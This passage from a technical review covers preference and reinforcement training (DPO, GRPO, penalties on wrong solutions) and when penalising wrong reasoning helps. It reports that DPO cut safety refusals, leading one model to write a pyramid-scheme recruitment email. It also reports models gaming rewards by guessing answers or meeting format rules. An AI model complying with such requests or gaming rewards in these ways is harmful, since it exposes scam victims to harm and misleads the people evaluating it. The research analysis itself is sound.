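In their most practical experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to each request, and a classifier labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it counted as the preferred one. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them. The models already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of the requests both responses were refusals.

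DPO made the models refuse less often. On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out requests. In one example, Llama originally wrote two nearly identical refusals to help recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. After training, it wrote the recruitment email. No part of the training rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety can't explain the change.

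The rejected responses came from the models themselves. The previous section gave reasons to expect less trouble from on-policy penalties, but this result shows that they can still cause it. When both responses are refusals, penalizing one also affects the other through their shared embeddings.

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies. The first adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss:

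loss = DPO loss − λ log π(y⁺|x)

The constant λ sets how strongly the extra term pushes on the preferred response. This push doesn't fade as the gap grows, so it can continue after the DPO weight has almost vanished. Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, a method for training problem solvers, uses this kind of term. The second remedy keeps only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. The third replaces the pairs with human-labelled ones, each containing one refusal and one non-refusal.

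| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma | Change in preferred log-probability, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with the supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

The supervised term and the filter both prevented the drop in refusals. The filter raised the refusal rate more, even though the preferred responses still lost a lot of log-probability. Most of the pairs it kept contained one refusal and one non-refusal, so the responses differed in the behavior the developer wanted to teach. The individual refusals in these pairs became less likely, but other refusals presumably took their place. A fall in the preferred response's probability is therefore a poor measure of harm by itself.

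Filtering discards most of the training data. The 5% filter left fewer than 20 of about 370 pairs. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more than that made the refusal rate drop again. The supervised term uses all the data, but it ties the model more closely to the wording of its positive examples.

### The same problem in reinforcement learning

With rewards of 1 and 0, GRPO also contrasts a group of right responses with a group of wrong ones, though it doesn't use fixed pairs. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for displacement in GRPO in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They sampled eight solutions per maths problem and kept the problems with both right and wrong solutions. For each remaining problem, they made one GRPO update, measured the change in the log-probability of the right solutions, and reset the model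 before the next problem.

The right solutions to many problems became less likely in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and only slightly more likely in two Qwen models. When Deng and colleagues removed the penalty on wrong solutions, the likelihood of right ones usually rose much more. They call the pattern "lazy" likelihood displacement because the definition includes right responses whose likelihood rises only slightly.

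The smallest gains came from problems where the wrong solutions were nearly right. One problem was to count the primes below 30 that are also odd. The right answer is 9, but a wrong solution correctly listed the primes, left 29 out of its list of odd numbers and got 8. GRPO penalises that whole solution, including the correct list. Deng and colleagues scored each token in the wrong solutions by how much they expected its penalty to hold back the right ones. Words that a right solution also needs, such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection", often scored high.

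Removing the penalty altogether didn't help. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1% on five maths benchmarks after GRPO, which includes the penalty, and 39.8% after training on right solutions only. Although the penalty kept the probability of right solutions down, it didn't hurt the model's accuracy and may have improved it slightly.

The paper's own remedy, NTHR, weakens the penalty on the high-scoring tokens. It raised the average score in all five settings tested, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-3B, came mostly from AMC, a contest benchmark where 12.5 points amounted to five questions. On the three larger benchmarks combined, the model did slightly worse with NTHR than without it.

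*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping team, reports a much more severe case. Its models answer questions by writing search queries and reading the results. GRPO training of such models often collapses, with the reward suddenly dropping to zero. Deng and colleagues found that the probability of correct responses stagnated at first, then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward was still rising. The probability then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training failed.

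The explanation again involves correct steps inside wrong responses. By step 140, about 60% of the first searches in wrong responses retrieved the same documents as the search in a correct response. GRPO penalised these searches for mistakes that came later, and the probability of the first search fell faster than that of the next step.

Their remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty whenever an update makes a step in a good response less likely, and applies it only to the tokens responsible for the drop. All four models they tested collapsed within 300 steps without the penalty, and none did with it. Average accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 35% to 48%. The 35% comes from the baseline's best checkpoint before collapse, which slightly favours the baseline. A penalty weight of 0.01 only delayed collapse by about 20 steps, while 0.2 prevented it.

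Deng and colleagues conclude that displacement is the core cause of the collapse. The timing supports them, because the decline began well before the reward fell. The success of LLDS is weaker evidence, because anything that limits how far the model moves in one update might stabilise training, whatever the cause of the collapse. The result is still a useful warning that the reward can keep improving while correct responses lose probability, as it did here for about 60 steps.

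### Weakening the push against the rejected response

Another group of remedies changes the DPO loss itself. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's change in log-probability by a factor f below 1:

loss = −log σ(β[log π(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x)] − fβ[log π(y⁻|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x)])

This breaks the tie in the earlier table. With f at 0.75, the loss is 0.08 if the right judgement becomes more likely and 0.13 if both judgements become less likely.

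Yang and colleagues show that one step of DPO-Shift differs from one step of DPO in its effect on both the preferred response's log-probability and a measure of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Both differences are proportional to 1 − f. On the average UltraFeedback pair, DPO-Shift gave a higher preferred log-probability and a smaller gap. A lower f therefore makes the preferred response more likely but separates it less well from the rejected one.

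It is uncertain whether DPO-Shift improves the model's answers. On MT-Bench, where another model marks answers out of ten, Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 after ordinary DPO, 6.12 with f at 0.5, 6.74 at 0.9 and 6.44 at 0.95. Differences of this size may be noise, and the best setting was different for Qwen 2-7B. Yang and colleagues also report that perplexity on held-out preferred responses was 4.5 with DPO-Shift, compared with 19.0 for DPO. This confirms that the method reduces displacement, but it is designed to improve almost the same quantity. When f was set to 1.05, which strengthens the push against rejected responses, the model's output became unreadable.

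Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, train models that describe images. They weaken the push against rejected responses that are already very unlikely, where the squeezing effect is strongest. DPO's own weight should fade for these responses, but it does so slowly, and is still 20% of its maximum when σ(βm) has reached 0.8. Their method, CW-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's term by a second weight, which approaches zero when the response's average log-probability per token under the model is well below a chosen floor.

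With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, CW-DPO scored 74.6% on MMMU, a test of questions about images, compared with 71.1% for DPO. CW-DPO also begins with a modified round of supervised fine-tuning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second weight. The method adds two settings to tune, the floor and how sharply the weight changes around it. The idea is attractive for a judge that trains on a bigger model's mistakes, because many of those mistakes may be ones the judge would seldom make.

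### What the two halves of DPO do during training

Log-probabilities show only the combined result of pushing one response up and another down. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separate the two with a method they call endpoint probing. They finish training, collect the final model's responses to new prompts and call these the endpoints. Then they return to each saved checkpoint and calculate

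δ = ∇L_end · ∇L

L_end is the loss for predicting the endpoints, which are the responses the model eventually gives, and L is the preferred or the rejected half of the DPO loss. A positive δ means that a small step on that half would move the model towards the endpoints. Because gradients add up, δ for the whole loss is the sum of the δs for the two halves. The endpoints aren't necessarily better responses, so a positive δ doesn't mean that a step improves the model.

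They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on UltraFeedback. On new prompts from the same dataset, the preferred half moved the model towards its final responses, while the rejected half had no clear effect of this kind. On prompts from a different dataset, the preferred half at first moved the model towards its final responses and the rejected half moved it away, but these effects reversed later in training. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar reversal on the unfamiliar prompts, as did a single run of online DPO, in which the model writes new pairs throughout training.

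To test whether the early resistance was useful or harmful, Wang and colleagues removed each half during the phase in which it opposed the other. They trained without the rejected half early on, and separately continued from a late checkpoint without the preferred half. With either change, a judge less often preferred the model's answers to those of the supervised model it started from. They conclude that each half acts as a regulariser, which keeps training from going too far, while the other half shapes the responses.

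Their improved version of DPO complicates this. It starts with only the preferred half, at double strength, and gradually replaces it with the rejected half. On Qwen3-1.7B, several such schedules won 84% to 88% of comparisons, against 72% for ordinary DPO. Leaving out the penalty early lowered the win rate at that stage, but schedules that did so finished ahead. The early restraint may therefore help without being necessary, at least when the preferred half is stronger. The win rates are not corrected for length, and judges often favour longer answers.

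The reversal doesn't occur in all training with penalties. In PPO and GRPO, the penalty on poor responses consistently pushed against the final responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that this keeps the model exploring alternatives, which would fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that training on wrong solutions preserves entropy.

### What this implies for evaluators

None of these experiments trained a judge, so applying their results to evaluators is an inference. The conditions for displacement seem to be present, though, because two judgements of the same input discuss the same two answers and often use the same words.

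DPO's reward and penalty cancel out on the opening that two judgements share, so the problem arises after they diverge. Both invented judgements about the soldiers correctly calculate 475 metres a day, but they state it at different points. DPO rewards "475" in one and penalises it in the other. Because the hidden embeddings at those points are probably similar, the penalty may also make the correct calculation less likely in the judgement that DPO is supposed to encourage.

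The right verdict is less likely to lose probability when the judge chooses between two answers. If almost all the probability belongs to "1" and "2", then making "1" more likely relative to "2" must also raise the probability of "1". Displacement requires a third option, such as another spelling of the same verdict or a refusal to choose. The Salesforce team's examples without critiques resemble Razin and colleagues' one-token experiments, and the Llama result suggests that other spellings are the most likely to gain probability. That would matter only if the program that reads the verdicts didn't recognise those spellings.

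Scores carry more risk. A judge that learns to prefer a score of 4 to a score of 5 might just learn to score lower, so that 3 or 2 becomes more likely and 4 less likely. This would be the same mistake as shifting probability from "No" to "Yes" after training against "Never".

A judgement has far more possible rationales than possible verdicts. Two judgements with opposite verdicts may contain the same kind of reasoning, such as when both praise the answers' style and miss the subtraction error. Such a pair resembles two responses that both comply with an unsafe request. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of compliant responses, refusals fell, just as they did with pairs of refusals. The closest equivalent of their filter would keep pairs in which one rationale finds the flaw and the other doesn't, but verdict labels can't identify those pairs.

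Displacement isn't always bad for a judge, either. Con-J's judgement about the soldiers reached the right verdict but praised the wrong answer as accurate, and a developer should want that rationale to become less likely. A supervised term would make it more likely, so the term is a good remedy only if the positive examples are sound, which a correct verdict doesn't guarantee.

A developer can calculate CHES before training with one pass over the data, and can track the log-probability of right judgements during training. Tracking isn't enough, because in the refusal experiment that number fell both when training went wrong and when the filter fixed it. To find out which rationales gained the lost probability, the developer has to sample new ones from the trained judge and compare them with those it wrote before training.

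## Does penalising wrong reasoning make a model solve problems better?

Penalising wrong reasoning often makes a model solve problems better, but the size of the gain depends on what else the training includes. Adding wrong solutions raised accuracy by about eight percentage points in some experiments, but in others it had no effect or made the model worse. Most of the evidence comes from solvers, models that work out answers themselves, because a program can check their final answers.

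### Pairs of right and wrong solutions

In early 2024, preference training was improving chatbots but doing little for reasoning, and sometimes harming it. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method for Llama-2-70B-Chat, a Meta model that is weak by current standards. The training set was about 7,500 school maths problems from GSM8K. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and a program sorted them into right and wrong by the final answer alone. The researchers added a human-written solution to the right ones in case the model had produced none. They made ten pairs of right and wrong solutions per problem, trained the model with DPO plus a supervised term on the right solutions, and repeated the process with the new model.

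Accuracy on the test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round and to 81.6% after four. One round of fine-tuning on the right solutions alone reached 65.2%, so the wrong solutions added about eight points in the first round. But they only helped in combination with the supervised term. Without it, DPO reached 61.8%, lower than fine-tuning on the right solutions alone, and the log-probability of the right solutions fell during training.

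Fine-tuning on right solutions raised the log-probability of wrong solutions almost as much as that of right ones, presumably because the two share so much wording. Pang and colleagues suggest that this is why it performed worse.

The supervised term doesn't always help. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that adding it to another form of iterative DPO made results worse, apparently because it narrowed the range of solutions the model wrote. The best model in that work had already gone through the supervised data three times, so it may not have needed more. That earlier training can't be the whole explanation, because Pang and colleagues also ran DPO without the term on a model that had first learned from the right solutions, and it reached only 60.3%.

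### Training on wrong solutions alone

Zhu and colleagues trained models on only their wrong solutions. The models wrote eight solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and a program gave each solution a reward of +1 if it was right or −1 if it was wrong. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on only the right solutions, and ran PPO and GRPO, which use both.

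They measured the results with Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy figure, so they drew a larger number n, counted the c correct ones and calculated, for each problem,

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong. Pass@k is the average over all problems. A problem that the model solves in 8 of 256 attempts contributes 0.03 to Pass@1, 0.90 to Pass@64 and 1 to Pass@256. Pass@1 therefore measures how often the model's attempts are right, while Pass@256 measures the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts.

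| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 88.4 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| Right solutions only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 91.2 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 93.6 | 95.5 |
| Both, with right solutions at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 90.2 | 95.3 | 96.7 |

A model trained with the penalty alone scored within a point of one trained with GRPO on a single attempt, although it was never rewarded for a correct solution. Training on right solutions also improved single-attempt results, but with four or more attempts that model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

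Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode, in which it doesn't reason at length before answering. Penalising only wrong solutions raised its Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO. Rewarding only right solutions didn't improve Pass@1, and reduced Pass@k on two of the three benchmarks.

Penalising wrong solutions alone helped at first, but Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy dropped noticeably after hundreds of updates. The version that kept the right solutions at a tenth of the weight didn't have this problem. The researchers suggest using the penalty by itself as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning.

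### Conflicting results on other models

Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are strong at maths. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and found that the penalty alone worked well only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model improved when trained on either correct or wrong solutions, though less than when trained on both. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the penalty made the reward fluctuate without steady progress, and the model ended up writing garbled characters. Tang and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps moving probability from likely tokens to others, some of them irrelevant, so the spreading of probability that Zhu and colleagues value can evidently go too far.

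The third model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Training it on only right solutions or only wrong ones damaged its reasoning. However, when Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on wrong solutions alone in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, it did about as well as with standard training.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from finishing within the token limit. On AIME 2024, a benchmark of competition problems, training on wrong solutions raised the model's score from 39.3% to 51.0% when it could write up to 8,192 tokens. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the score barely changed, going from 55.3% to 54.9%. Training had also cut solutions off at 8,192 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong, so the penalty probably taught the model to reach an answer before the limit, which is useful but different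 from avoiding mistakes.

Results from a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, support the penalty more strongly. Its average on four benchmarks outside the training material rose from 41.3% to 46.1% after training on wrong solutions alone, and to 44.9% after training on both right and wrong ones. Training on wrong solutions alone also made it better at handling distracting text in the prompt. In a longer, three-stage run, this method averaged 49.0% over ten tests, compared with 47.5% for standard training, and showed no sign of the late decline that Zhu and colleagues saw.

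The results may conflict partly because the methods treated unsolved problems differently. Mu and colleagues calculated GRPO's weights for all the solutions to a problem before dropping the right ones, so problems with only wrong solutions had no effect on training. Zhu and colleagues, whose approach Tang and colleagues followed, gave every wrong solution −1, even if the model never solved the problem. On such problems, the model may have no good alternative to which it can shift the probability taken from the wrong solutions.

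Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found direct evidence that training on problems where all of a model's solutions are wrong does harm. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with REINFORCE, a simple method, using a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Leaving out problems where all four of the model's solutions were wrong raised reward more than any other change they tested. Leaving out problems where all four were right had little effect. They conclude that GRPO does well mainly because it ignores groups of solutions that are all wrong.

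*Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that models can learn from all-wrong groups. The paper changes how GRPO assigns credit in those groups and reports gains from training only on wrong solutions. Discarding wrong solutions sometimes left models below the baseline, because they overfitted to problems they could already solve. The harm that Xiong and colleagues found may therefore come from giving every solution the same penalty rather than from the wrong solutions themselves.

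### How much of the gain comes from the penalty?

Papers on these methods often change the right and wrong examples at the same time, so their headline results can be misleading. For example, Ni and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 32.5% of the test puzzles after standard fine-tuning on its own successful attempts. Their best version, which learned from a larger set of successes and applied the unlikelihood loss to failures, solved 57.4%. But a version trained on successes from classic search programs instead of the model's own solved 56.1% without any penalty.

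The penalty improved the result in 30 of 36 comparisons, usually by less than four points. The largest gain was seven points on Game of 24, a related puzzle with 100 test cases. The gains may be small partly because the penalty had a low weight, 0.001 or less.

The penalty had a larger effect when the model used tree search, in which it proposes several next steps, rates them and continues from the promising ones. With the same right examples, adding the penalty raised one search method's score from 22.2% to 28.6% and another's from 17.5% to 28.9%. This is perhaps the most relevant solver result for judges, because the model's own ratings guide the search. The scores don't show whether the model became better at recognising bad steps or just proposed fewer of them.

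OXA is a method for fine-tuning a model before reinforcement learning. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 50,000 correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1 to which it assigned a low probability, and applied the unlikelihood loss to 50,000 wrong solutions to which it assigned a high probability. Almost all the benefit came from the choice of correct solutions, which raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on six maths benchmarks from 20.2%, with randomly chosen solutions, to 26.2%. Adding the penalty then lowered the average slightly, even though penalising likely mistakes should be the favourable case, since it avoids the squeezing effect.

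The case for OXA's penalty is that it preserves entropy, which should help the model explore during reinforcement learning. The benefit after that stage is too small to be convincing. The smaller model scored 29.0% with the penalty and 28.4% without it, and the larger one scored 41.3% either way.

Xiong and colleagues compared GRPO with RAFT++, which also has the model write new solutions throughout training but trains it only on the correct ones. The model improved faster with RAFT++ for about 100 rounds. Then its entropy fell, its progress slowed and GRPO overtook RAFT++, but the final difference was tiny.

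*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) found a much larger difference on a synthetic counting task. Chaudhry registered the main comparisons before training and tuned the right-only method carefully, but used a standard recipe for GRPO. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy was 67.3% before training and 66.9% after one round of fine-tuning on its own right solutions. Sampling new solutions three times during training raised it to 70.1%, and GRPO raised it to 77.8%.

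| Experiment | Right examples only | Right and wrong examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood loss, 7B model, Countdown, successes from search programs | 56.1 | 57.1 | +1.0 |
| OXA, 1.5B model, six maths benchmarks | 26.2 | 25.6 | −0.6 |
| OXA, 7B model, six maths benchmarks | 38.8 | 37.0 | −1.8 |
| RAFT++ and GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three maths benchmarks | 56.1 | 56.3 | +0.2 |
| RAFT++ and GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B, three maths benchmarks | 27.6 | 28.4 | +0.8 |
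| Repeated fine-tuning and GRPO, counting task | 70.1 | 77.8 | +7.7 |

The last row probably overstates the value of the penalty, because GRPO also sampled from the current model 300 times rather than three and gives extra weight to rare successes. If one solution out of eight is right, it gets a weight of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. Most of GRPO's gain was on hard problems, where right solutions are rare. Ordinary fine-tuning trains on few of these solutions, because the successes it collects come mostly from easy problems. GRPO may have done better on hard problems because it rewarded the rare successes strongly, rather than because it penalised the failures.

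### Evidence that rejected examples matter little or do harm

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the preferred responses matter far more than the rejected ones. When they kept the preferred responses fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, DPO's results changed little. When they did the reverse, better preferred responses consistently improved the results. They also derive the distribution that minimises the DPO loss:

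π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

Here π_w and π_l are the distributions of the preferred and rejected responses. Two sets of rejected responses can produce nearly the same model if they differ only in responses that rarely appear in the preferred set.

Rejected responses can still matter under the formula. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10, so doubling a response's share of the rejected set would make it about 1,000 times less likely relative to other responses. The experiments are better evidence than the formula, but they varied the quality of the rejected responses rather than leaving them out. Leaving them out lowered the score of Pang and colleagues' model by eight points. Plausibly, DPO needs some wrong examples but isn't very sensitive to which ones it gets.

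*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) found that the choice of wrong solutions matters a great deal. Across three models and seven benchmarks, simple ways of choosing them often produced worse results than ordinary reinforcement learning.

*R³L* (2026) argues that penalties also destabilise GRPO when most sampled solutions are wrong. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a case of this in models that answer questions by searching for documents. Penalties outweighed rewards for almost all of training, and the models' language became incoherent. Many of the wrong responses were well-formed text, so penalising them also pushed the models away from coherent writing, and there were too few right responses to counteract this.

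Removing wrong solutions can also harm training. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) trained small models on GSM8K with right solutions only. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, collapsed within 20 steps into giving very short, useless answers. Two slightly larger models didn't collapse, but their rewards stopped improving and their answers gradually got shorter.

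### Recognising errors or clearing the way

When the penalty works, it might teach the model to recognise errors, or it might suppress bad habits that kept the model from using abilities it already had. Zhu and colleagues favour the second explanation. Their best evidence is that Qwen3-4B already scored 94.5% in thinking mode before this training, so the 94.0% it reached in non-thinking mode after the penalty needn't involve any new mathematical ability.

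The Pass@k curves also fit this view. Training on wrong solutions raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's Pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points but left its Pass@256 unchanged. Chaudhry's GRPO models became far more reliable on the counting task, but with 64 attempts they solved 96% to 97% of the problems, down from 98% before training. In both cases, training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

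However, a model that had learned to recognise its errors could produce the same curve. Suppose a solver notices a mistake, abandons the attempt, and starts again with a solution it could already write before training. Its Pass@1 would rise, but its Pass@256 might not change. The curve can help show whether training let the model solve new problems, but not why the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve.

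Pass@256 isn't a very sensitive test of new ability. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved every problem in AMC23, another contest benchmark, within 256 attempts, so its score couldn't rise. On AIME 2025, training on wrong solutions raised Pass@256 from 46.7% to 53.3%, but the benchmark has only 30 problems, so the model solved just two more.

Tang and colleagues tried to measure new reasoning more directly. They counted the short word sequences in each solution that had not appeared earlier in training, and found the most after training on wrong solutions alone. They interpret this as the model discovering new reasoning paths. But garbled text also contains many new sequences, so the count can't distinguish new reasoning from noise.

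A more direct test would ask a solver to find the mistakes in flawed solutions, both before and after training. Zhu and colleagues didn't do this, and Ni and colleagues' tree search only approximates it. For now, the idea that the penalty suppresses wrong reasoning is better supported than the idea that it teaches the solver to recognise mistakes, mainly because the penalty works best on models that already have the relevant knowledge.

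### Right answers from unsound steps

Solvers, like judges, can reach correct answers without sound reasoning. When Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on correct solutions only, the reward fell sharply and then recovered, but the model had learned to guess answers instead of working through the steps. The small models trained on correct solutions only did the same on Countdown, giving answers with no reasoning.

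Formatting can also raise a score. In one of Chaudhry's control runs, the model earned a reward for stating a final answer, right or wrong, within the length limit. Its average accuracy on sampled solutions rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, but its accuracy fell slightly when it always chose its most likely token. Whether training appears to have worked can therefore depend on how accuracy is measured.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) provides evidence that flawed steps in solutions with right answers affect training. It used a step-by-step grader to remove solutions that had right answers but flawed steps, or wrong answers but good steps. Filtering the solutions with right answers helped more. If right answers reliably came from good steps, that filtering would have made little difference.

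Pass@k makes the problem worse at high values of k, because a single lucky attempt counts as a success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts on about 23% of the problems. Ni and colleagues avoided this in Game of 24 by checking every step as well as the answer, so a higher score there does mean more solutions with sound reasoning. Steps are easy to check in arithmetic puzzles but much harder to check in written argument.

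Lucky guesses would inflate Pass@k far more for a judge choosing between two answers. A judge that guessed at random would be right at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time.

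## Which wrong examples, and which parts of them, carry the lesson?

Models seem to learn most from wrong examples that closely resemble right ones and differ in little besides the mistake. Within a wrong trace, they learn mostly from the step where the reasoning fails. Most of the evidence comes from solvers, and it is in some tension with the finding that training on similar pairs can make right responses less likely.

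### A model learns whatever separates the two sides

DPO's loss falls as the model favours the preferred text more strongly over the rejected one, and the model can learn to do this from any consistent difference between them. Suppose a developer pairs the invented sound judgement about the soldiers with this rejected one, also invented: "Answer 1 good because is clear and steps good. Better answer: 1." The sound judgement includes the subtraction that gives the 1,400, but it is also longer and grammatical. A judge can lower the loss on this pair by learning either to check the subtraction or to avoid broken English.

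A simplified model shows which lesson comes first. Give each judgement a 1 or a 0 for each feature f_i, such as being grammatical or finding the flaw, and let training adjust a weight w_i that sets how much the feature adds to the log-probability. The gap and the change in each weight after one DPO step of size η are then

m = Σ w_i (f_i⁺ − f_i⁻)

Δw_i = ηβ σ(−βm) (f_i⁺ − f_i⁻)

Training doesn't update the weight on a feature that is the same in the preferred and rejected judgements. If only the preferred judgement is grammatical in 95% of pairs, and only it finds the flaw in 40%, the weight on grammar initially grows about 2.4 times as fast as the weight on finding the flaw. This growth also widens the margin m between the two judgements, which shrinks σ(−βm) and weakens later updates towards finding the flaw. The obvious remedy is to make rejected traces that match the preferred ones except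 for the mistake.

### Changed digits and weaker models

In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) compared two easy ways of making wrong steps. They split the human-written solutions to GSM8K's training problems into about 34,000 steps. In one method, a program replaced each digit in a step at random and left the other characters unchanged. In the other, a smaller model wrote the next step. They changed the digits in these steps too, because the smaller model may well get a step right. They then used DPO to train Falcon2-11B, which had already learned from the right steps.

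| Rejected steps | GSM8K | AQuA (algebra) | ARC-Challenge (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, before any training | 54.7 | 31.5 | 76.1 |
| None, supervised fine-tuning only | 55.4 | 30.7 | 75.6 |
| Right step with changed digits | 58.9 | 35.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-2B's step with changed digits | 53.7 | 29.9 | 75.9 |
| Llama-7B's step with changed digits | 56.1 | 30.7 | 77.1 |

Changing the digits in the right step worked best on both maths tests. Using three rejected steps for every right one raised the GSM8K score slightly, to 59.3%, when the program made the rejected steps by changing only digits, but lowered it to 51.4% when Gemma wrote them and 54.5% when Llama did. The simplified model would predict this, because a step by Gemma differs from a human-written one in style as well as in its numbers, so more such pairs give the model being trained more practice at telling the two styles apart.

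The differences on the other tests are small. AQuA has 254 questions, so the four-point gap there is 11 questions, and Llama's lead on ARC-Challenge is about 12 questions out of 1,172. The changed digits are also unrealistic mistakes, since hardly any solver would halve 950 and get 802. They still worked on GSM8K, which suggests that a mistake needn't be convincing as long as nothing else reveals it.

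### Plausible wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, varied the plausibility of the wrong answers themselves. Their method, Likra, doesn't penalise anything during training. It trains one copy of a model to produce right answers and another to produce wrong ones, then scores each option in a multiple-choice question as follows:

score = log p₊(answer | question) − log p₋(answer | question)

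Here p₊ comes from the copy trained on right answers and p₋ from the copy trained on wrong ones. On ARC-Challenge, Mistral-7B scored 60% before training and 66% after training on right answers. Subtracting the log-probabilities of the copy trained on wrong answers raised this to 81%. Most of the gain, nearly 15 points, came as the number of wrong answers rose from 64 to 128.

Hamdan and Yuret tried different kinds of wrong answers, and plausible ones helped most. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", the plausible wrong answer was "salt water", one of the question's own options. They also tried "reduce the energy requirements", which answers a different science question, and "is playing the piano", from an unrelated test. Training the first copy on right answers had hardly lowered the likelihood it gave to plausible wrong ones, so the second copy could correct this.

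Even the unrelated answers, which contain no information about mistakes in science, raised accuracy to about 70%. Subtracting a second model's log-probabilities may help by cancelling whatever makes an answer likely regardless of the question, such as common wording. The method's 96% score on HellaSwag, which asks how a passage continues, warrants even more caution. A language model wrote that test's wrong endings and people wrote the right ones, so the second model may have learned to recognise machine-written text.

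*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* tests plausible mistakes in whole solutions, and with an actual penalty. It trains a separate generator, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write solutions that look right but aren't. The generator learns through GRPO with this reward:

- A well-formatted solution with a wrong answer earns 1, plus bonuses for how sound a reward model and a judge find it.
- A well-formatted solution with a right answer earns only the judge's bonus.
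- A badly formatted solution earns −1.

The target model is then trained with DPO, with its own right solutions as the preferred examples and the generator's solutions as the rejected ones. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks.

| Model | After reinforcement learning | After DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | After DPO with plausible wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
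| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

The gains over reinforcement learning are 0.3 to 0.6 points, well below the 2.03% in the paper's abstract. The paper's averages are lower because they divide the seven scores by eight. The gains over ordinary wrong solutions are larger, especially for the 3B model. For Llama, the rejected solutions come from a Qwen model and the preferred ones from Llama, so the two again differ in writing style, which may be why Llama gained least.

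An ablation in the same paper gives more direct evidence that superficial differences can undermine training. Without the format rule, the generator can produce a solution that counts as wrong simply by leaving out the answer. Using these solutions as negatives lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on five maths benchmarks from 33.3% to 31.5%. With the rule, the average rose to 34.5%.

### Finding the step that went wrong

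Even a well-chosen wrong trace contains a lot of good reasoning because, as *Step-Controlled DPO* (2024) points out, the error often comes late. The paper's method excludes the opening part of the solution from the comparison. It samples the rest of the rejected version at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choices more random and mistakes more likely.

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, reduce the comparison to a single step. If s_<k stands for the correct steps before step k, s⁺ for a correct next step and s⁻ for a wrong one, the loss is

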